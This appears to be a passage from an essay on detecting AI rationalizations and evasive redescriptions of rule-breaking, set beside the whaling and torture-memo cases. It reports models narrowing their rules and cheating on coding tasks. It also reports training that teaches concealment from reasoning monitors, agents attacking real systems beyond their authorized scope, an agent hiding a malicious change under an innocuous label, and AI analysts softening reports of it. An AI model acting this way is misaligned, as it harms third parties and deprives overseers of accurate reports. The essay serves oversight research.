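A model can also repeat its rules accurately without following them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes in a fictional world. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

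Ordinary conversation didn't reveal the difference. The two versions knew the charter's clauses about equally well and said at similar rates that they preferred following rules to making a profit. In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that reasoned in writing. In its reasoning, the model often brought up ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before making the profitable choice anyway.

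The supervisor therefore learns little by asking the AI whether it accepts the rule about people in the bay. It would be more useful to ask how the rule applies to the operation in front of her. If the AI answers that the press will only compress the man, she can see that it has redescribed the operation to avoid the rule.

### What a reader can catch

The arguments that Khursheed and colleagues quote are easy to see through. A shiv is small, but its size doesn't change what it does to someone's body. Stealing with a credit card isn't violent, but it still harms the card's owner. These redescriptions are in plain language, and following them requires no unfamiliar physics or long calculation. The models used the familiar concept of harm and left out part of it, rather than replacing it with a concept that people lack, so a reader who shares the concept can say which part is missing. This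 is good evidence that shared concepts can help an overseer recognize an evasive redescription and contest it.

The evidence is weaker on how often an overseer would notice without help. An AI judge used a list of excuses to label the reasoning, and it labelled only reasoning that had led to harmful answers. The supervisor would have no such list and wouldn't know beforehand which proposals were harmful. If she flagged every statement that a rule doesn't cover a case, she would also flag the medic's. The study doesn't report how often the same phrases appear before harmless answers, so she can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

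Reading a model's reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. Howe and Carroll found that a small model acting as a judge could approve an answer after reading the reasoning behind it, even though it had flagged the same answer when shown it alone. A larger judge made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 answers. They also report that large reasoning models detect motivated reasoning about as well as people do, but the only person in that comparison was one of the researchers, who rated 50 examples on a five-point scale. The large model gave the same score in 27 cases and was within one point in 46.

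Persuasive arguments easily swayed people in other experiments, so the supervisor may be more like the small judge than she would like. She could protect herself by deciding on the proposal before reading the AI's reasoning. If the reasoning then changes her mind, she should be able to name the fact that changed it and check that fact separately.

### Rationalizations that leave no trace in the text

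Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains nothing that would alert an overseer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a supposed expert's opinion. They counted the reasoning as motivated if the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer. They then excluded every case where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. The remaining reasoning looked ordinary, even though the model gave a different answer without the hint.

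For these cases, the researchers trained probes, which are programs that make predictions from a model's internal activity. A probe applied after the model had finished reasoning detected motivated reasoning better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text. Another probe, applied before the model had written any reasoning, did about as well as GPT-5 nano. An overseer with access to the AI's internal activity might therefore detect rationalizations that she couldn't find by reading. But a probe would not identify what was wrong with the argument, so she would have reason to be suspicious without anything specific to contest.

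The comparison with and without a hint may be easier to use in a factory than the probes. The supervisor could submit the same operation to the AI twice, once with an urgent delivery deadline and once without, and ask each time whether the operation would crush anyone. The deadline has no bearing on that question, so a changed answer would be good evidence of motivated reasoning, even if both explanations sound sensible. An AI that recognized the test could give consistent answers, so passing it would prove much less than failing it.

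Khursheed and colleagues found another reason not to rely on readable excuses. When they rewarded some models for cheating on programming tasks, those trained on a constitution learned to cheat despite their rule against gaming evaluations. On one of two sets of test tasks, all three AI monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's. The gap seems to come mostly from which tasks the models cheated on, because the monitors did about equally well across models on the 70 tasks where every model cheated. The two more capable monitors caught the same amount of cheating whether or not they could read the models' reasoning.

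Developers could also make rationalizations harder to find by trying to eliminate them. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Khursheed and colleagues, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions. In Khursheed and colleagues' own study, the judges that set the rewards never saw the reasoning, so the models had no incentive to hide their excuses. That may be part of why the excuses stayed readable. A factory could use such excuses as a warning, but would risk losing it by penalizing the AI for writing them down.

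### How far the results carry

The models were small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Howe and Carroll used one with 8 billion parameters and ran each experiment once, Mirtaheri and Belkin used models with 4 to 8 billion, and Khursheed and colleagues used one with 20 billion. A more capable model might break fewer rules, or it might produce better arguments than "just a small weapon". These excuses were easy to answer partly because they were crude, and a more capable model could choose one that relied on facts the supervisor couldn't check.

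The experimenters also chose the rewards. Khursheed and colleagues call their training "very contrived" because they deliberately rewarded the harmful behaviour and half of the training requests were in the recast form. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicted with its rules, and ask whether a small share of such data would matter. The ship experiment suggests that it can, since 2% was enough to reverse the model's choices. However, the other 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer the charter to profit. Khursheed and colleagues think that rewards that conflicted with models' rules may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew.

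No human overseers took part in the main study. To check their AI judge's labels, Khursheed and colleagues had another AI model relabel 250 answers. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows the labels are consistent, but two AI judges could share a blind spot, and neither had to decide within ninety seconds or meet a production target.

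A direct test would give people a rule and a set of proposals, some harmful and some harmless, and vary whether they saw the AI's reasoning before deciding. The rules in these experiments concerned harm, cheating, money and ships, so the test should include one about people's bodies. A rule that uses the word "pierce" might be harder for a model to narrow than one that uses "serious harm", because there is less room to argue about what counts as piercing than about what counts as serious.

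## Court cases and AI incidents in which a redescription was examined

Judges and government lawyers have faced the supervisor's problem outside the laboratory. In two well-documented disputes, over whaling and interrogation, everyone had the concept the rule depended on. They knew what killing a whale was and agreed that torture was forbidden, but they argued over descriptions that would put the act outside the rule.

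### Whaling described as research

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. But Article VIII of the whaling treaty lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts this whaling from the treaty's other rules. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over the next 18 years. Under a second programme, JARPA II, which started in 2005, Japan aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued in 2010, claiming that JARPA II was not research in the treaty's sense.

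In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that whether Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, was for scientific research could not depend simply on Japan's own view of it. The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation, including its killing of whales, were reasonable ways to achieve its stated objectives. They called this test objective because it does not depend on the intentions of individual officials. An official's wish for whale meat does not stop a programme from being research, but it can't justify killing more whales than the research needs. Selling the meat, which the treaty allows, did not by itself disqualify the programme either.

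The Court also declined to define "scientific research". The judges thought Australia's four proposed criteria described good research rather than what the treaty meant by the term. They instead took Japan's objectives as given and asked whether someone pursuing them would have run the programme this way.

The judges accepted that researchers could not get some of the data without killing whales, but found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace part of the killing. JARPA II had about double the minke target of the earlier programme, although the aims of the two overlapped considerably. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin whales and humpbacks were too small to provide the information it wanted. The whalers also departed from the plan, killing 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in several later ones and only 103 in 2012–13. Over seven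 seasons they took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan kept its targets while saying it could get meaningful results from much smaller catches, which suggested that the targets were larger than the research required. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which together referred to nine whales, according to WGBH's *Japanese Fleet Kills 333 Whales in the Antarctic* (2016).

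The Court concluded, by twelve votes to four, that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research but that its permits were not "for purposes of" research. It ordered Japan to revoke them. The judges found that funding considerations had played a role in the program's design, but they did not rule on Japan's real purpose. DW's *Japan kills 333 whales in annual Antarctic hunt* incorrectly describes the judgment as a ruling that the real purpose was to hunt for meat.

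Some of the dissenters thought the majority had avoided the question. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* argues that the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine the aims pursued, and it finds no manifest mismatch between Japan's aims and its methods. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objects that the majority could not call the activities scientific research and then deny that the permits were for research. But a programme can contain real research and still kill far more animals than the research needs. Yusuf also thought the Whaling Commission's scientists should review research plans. This objection is stronger, because a court has no special skill in choosing sample sizes.

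The factory supervisor could use the same test. If the AI describes closing the press as cleaning bay 4, she can accept that cleaning is the aim and ask whether anyone who wanted only a clean bay would close the press on 70 kg of material. She can do this without a theory of the AI's intentions and without imposing her own definition of cleaning.

The Court also closed a loophole that neither side had tried to use. Two of the three rules that Australia invoked mention only "commercial" whaling, so a government might claim that its whaling was neither commercial nor scientific. The judges held that the rules cover all whaling outside the exceptions for research and for aboriginal subsistence. A factory rule could likewise forbid any contact with a worker's body that doesn't fit a listed exception. The AI then couldn't avoid the rule by inventing a new category for the contact, such as an internal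 adjustment of the production line.

### How the whaling continued

The order applied only to JARPA II. Australia had also asked for an order against any future permits that were not for research, but the Court thought this unnecessary because the treaty already forbade them. The Court expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning.

After the judgment, Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt and drew up a new programme. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Outline of the Plan for the New Scientific Whale Research Program* gives the aims as improving the data used to manage minke whales and modelling the Antarctic ecosystem. The judges had criticized JARPA II, the previous programme, for having no end date, and the new plan ran for 12 years with a review after six. Japan dropped fin and humpback whales from the plan and cut the yearly target to 333 minke whales. A Fisheries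 Agency official said the plan followed the suggestions in the judgment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan whale quota*.

A panel of the Whaling Commission said in April 2015 that Japan had not yet demonstrated a need to kill whales for the research, as DW's *Japan's whaling fleet sails again* reports. The fleet sailed later that year anyway. The Commission's scientists can review and comment on permits, but each government issues its own. Whalers killed 333 minke whales in each of the first two seasons, more than three times as many as in 2012–13.

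The new plan had a lower target and may have been better science. It also shows the weakness of judging a description by how well it fits the act, because a describer who learns what the judges look for can change the plan to fit the description. If the supervisor rejects "cleaning" because nobody cleans with a press, the AI may come back with a plan to spray solvent.

### A narrower meaning for "torture"

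American law makes it a crime for anyone acting with official authority to commit torture abroad, and defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". In 2002 the White House counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel how this applied to interrogations. *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Bybee, 2002) began with dictionaries, which define severe pain as pain that is hard to endure. It then turned to laws on health benefits because they also contain the words "severe pain". Those laws define an emergency as a condition whose symptoms, which can include severe pain, are so acute that a sensible person would expect serious harm without immediate treatment.

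From this he concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a grave injury, such as death, organ failure or impaired bodily function. This doesn't follow, because in the health laws severe pain is a warning that something may be badly wrong, and someone with an abscessed tooth can be in severe pain while every organ works. If only grave injuries could cause severe pain, the laws would not need to mention the expected harm separately. Bybee kept the word "severe" but raised its threshold, much as the models trained on a constitution kept the word "harm" but narrowed it to physical harm.

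He narrowed the required intention too. Causing severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective". In theory, even knowing for certain that the pain would result was not enough, although he expected a jury to infer intent from such knowledge. An interrogator who wanted only information could therefore try to call the pain a side effect, so the closeness problem arises here in a criminal statute. On the same day, in the Justice Department's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), the office told the CIA whether particular conduct toward one prisoner would break the law.

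The Justice Department withdrew Bybee's memorandum in June 2004, after people inside and outside the office had questioned it, and replaced it that December. The replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), rejected the comparison with organ failure and recognized severe physical suffering as distinct from severe pain. In a footnote, the department's lawyers said they had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of the conclusions would change, so what those opinions had permitted remained permitted.

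An overseer can persuade an AI to correct its wording without changing the decision that the wording was used to justify. If the supervisor gets the AI to admit that compressing a man is crushing him, she should also check that it has withdrawn the operation.

### What the lawyers did not know

The interrogations took place in secret prisons abroad, so outsiders could not compare the definition with the acts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began a review in 2009. It approved a study of more than 6,700 pages in 2012 and released a summary in December 2014, according to the website Document Afterlives.

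According to Middle East Eye's *US Senate CIA torture report*, the Senate committee found that the interrogations were far worse than the CIA had told policymakers, and that the agency had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information, which prevented a proper legal analysis. In 2005, for example, the CIA made claims to the department that the committee called "incongruent" with the actual programme, and these claims led to important legal opinions, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). The Center also reports that some internal CIA documents described the techniques as including torture, so at least some people at the agency had recognized this.

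Many people dispute the committee's findings. Democrats on the committee ran the inquiry, and its Republican members published a dissent of more than 100 pages. Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014) covers both the dissent and the CIA's response. John Brennan, the CIA's director, rejected the claim that the agency had misled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014). But the 2002 definition and the 2004 footnote are public and don't depend on the Senate's account.

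The two cases compare as follows on the five conditions.

| Condition | Whaling | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | Yes, without an agreed definition of research | Yes in ordinary speech, but Bybee narrowed the legal term |
| Facts reach the overseer | Largely, through research plans and catch figures | No, by the Senate committee's account |
| Translation in time | More than 8 years after JARPA II began | 22 months for the definition, 12 years for a public account of the acts |
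| Verdict survives argument | Yes, by twelve votes to four | The new definition did, but earlier conclusions stood beside it |
| Someone can act | Japan lost its permits and issued new ones | The department withdrew the memorandum but kept the conclusions |

The cases differ most in the facts available to the reviewers. Japan had to send its research plan to the Commission's scientists, and Australia had the standing to sue and the money to hire experts. The judges could compare Japan's description with the number of whales killed. The Justice Department's lawyers relied on descriptions from the agency that wanted their approval, which put them in the same position as the factory supervisor. They had also loosened the rule themselves, so they were comparing a mild account of the acts with a high threshold for the crime.

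Both translations came after the harm. A judgment after eight years can still protect whales in later seasons, but a verdict can protect the worker in bay 4 only if it comes before the press closes. The cases also make the examination of redescriptions look more common than it is, because a description nobody questioned would not have led to a judgment or a Senate study.

### Three models that met real systems in a test

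Unlike the two human cases, the AI incidents of 2026 left a record of the describer's reasoning as it acted. AI companies test their models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organization's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations during such tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached and entered real systems.

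Four of the six involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company. In all four, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, instead questioned whether its setting was real. Early in its run it noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The authorities and the date were genuine. It never reconsidered, and when outside systems began to respond, it took them for scripted parts of the test. Its actions affected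 15 real systems.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, also treated real computers as simulated at first. Later it noticed that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being prompted.

Opus 4.7's reasoning resembles the claim that a worker is part of the production line during his shift. The model accepted that the company was real but broadened its definition of the exercise to include it. Mythos 5's conclusion is closer to "Bay 4 is empty", except that the model seems to have believed its own conclusion. Neither model was addressing an overseer, but a person who had read only their conclusions would have approved of both.

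Anthropic thinks the models mostly acted on false beliefs. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic says that when a model recognized a real system and kept going, the model assumed this was part of the challenge. That explanation fits the two Opus 4.7 runs in which the model reasoned this way, but Anthropic reports no such reasoning for the other two. The company is also judging its own product, though it was arranging an outside review. It concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. It also warns that three isolated incidents cannot show that newer models behave better.

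### Telling an evasion from an error

One way to tell them apart is to examine how the model weighed its evidence. An observation favours "simulation" over "real" only to the extent that it is more likely in a simulation. Suppose a model puts the probability that it is in a simulation at 50%, and estimates that all simulated computers and 99% of real ones show the year 2026. Seeing that year should raise the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%. A model that treats such weak evidence as proof, and does so only when the conclusion is convenient, appears to be reasoning toward a predetermined conclusion.

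But the same mistake can be innocent. A model's training data end before people use it, so it may treat an earlier year as the present. If it assigns only a 5% probability to a real computer showing 2026, the date should raise its confidence to 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%. Investigators can test this by showing the model the same date in an ordinary conversation where nothing depends on the answer. If it calls the date fake there too, it probably has the year wrong, but if it accepts the date without comment, its scepticism during the test looks motivated.

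They could also restart a run just before the model reached its conclusion and change what it stands to gain, just as the supervisor could submit an operation with and without a delivery deadline. If the model believes it is in a simulation only when that belief lets it continue, it is not simply mistaken. Or they could tell the model plainly that the target is real and its owner has not agreed, just as the supervisor could tell the AI that someone is in the bay. If the model then finds a new reason to go on, the false belief was not what kept it going, though stopping would prove much less.

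The distinction excuses less than it seems to. A model that is 95% sure it is in a simulation still has a one in twenty chance of harming strangers if it continues, whereas stopping in a simulation only loses it a point on a test. By the same reasoning, an AI that is 95% sure bay 4 contains a training dummy should leave the press open until someone has looked.

### Agents that described the breach correctly

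In a larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. False belief does not explain this incident. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part.

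The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one noted. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part, and another avoided some damaging options but continued with the rest. Such concerns rarely changed what agents did. These findings come partly from automated searches of 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, so they are better evidence that this pattern occurred than of how often it did.

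This result complicates the argument about shared concepts. The agents applied the idea of authorized scope as their overseers would have and described the attack accurately and without evasion, but doing so didn't restrain them. Their description would still have helped a person who read it in time, because she could have used the agents' own words to object.

Anthropic suggests that its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. OpenAI's instructions limited its agents to one specified weakness in their assigned target, and the agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways around it. Clearer instructions may therefore prevent honest mistakes but do little to stop an agent that already knows it is out of bounds.

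### AI analysts that soften what they report

METR's investigators could not read the whole record themselves because it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

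In one transcript, an agent had attached an innocuous description to a malicious change. An AI analyst's write-up did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the write-up substantially misleading. The investigators then had another AI analyst review the behaviour, and it replied that the write-up may have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the owner might have approved it too. The agent was using stolen credentials, so it is hard to see why it would have thought the owner might approve.

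METR did not see either analyst lie outright, and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An evasive redescription can therefore reach an overseer through an intermediary that isn't trying to deceive her. The agent chooses a harmless-sounding label, the analyst repeats its tone, and the overseer reads a summary that suggests nothing important happened.

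The milder reading may sometimes be correct. An AI analyst argued that when another agent looked for an option that would seem "less suspicious", it meant less suspicious to an automated filter rather than to a person. Someone who sees only the analyst's conclusion can't tell whether it is a fair correction or too lenient.

METR thought different instructions could partly reduce these problems. For each event, an overseer might require the analyst to quote what the agent called the action, state what the action did, and name who had the authority to approve it. She would then see any harmless label next to the harmful effect it described, and could check the quotations without reading a million tokens. She could also choose an analyst built on a different model from the one being investigated, although two models may share tendencies.

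### Six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's reviewers had the opposite difficulty, because nearly all the runs they had to check were harmless. A reviewer who read the reasoning in all 141,006 runs, recognized all six bad ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only 6 of her 1,416 flags would be real. At ten minutes each, investigating the flags would take 236 hours, about six working weeks. Anyone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.6% of the time, which makes it hard to keep reading them carefully. For half of the flags to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 23,500.

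Spot checks would do no better, because a random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 55,400 runs.

A second reviewer with the same 1% error rate could cut the false alarms to about 14, but only if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, which they probably would not if both were judging the wording. "This must be part of the exercise" is a rationalization in two of the Opus 4.7 runs, but it is true in a properly sealed test. A reviewer who looked for that sentence would flag many models that had understood their situation correctly.

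The 1% figure is only an illustration, since Anthropic did not publish an error rate, and there may have been more affected runs than the six it found. Its reviewers began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day by looking for signs that a model had reached the internet. Whether a connection was made doesn't depend on how the model described it. If one harmless run in 10,000 showed such signs, the search would produce about 14 false alarms alongside the six real cases, few enough for people to read them all carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have exposed the problem sooner. Neither of the two affected organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

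The supervisor can save her attention in the same way. A sensor that detects a person in bay 4 can flag the few proposals in which someone might be harmed. She can then read those closely, looking at what the sensor recorded before what the AI called it. But the sensor has to detect the right thing, and one that detects people near the press would miss vapour drifting in from bay 3.
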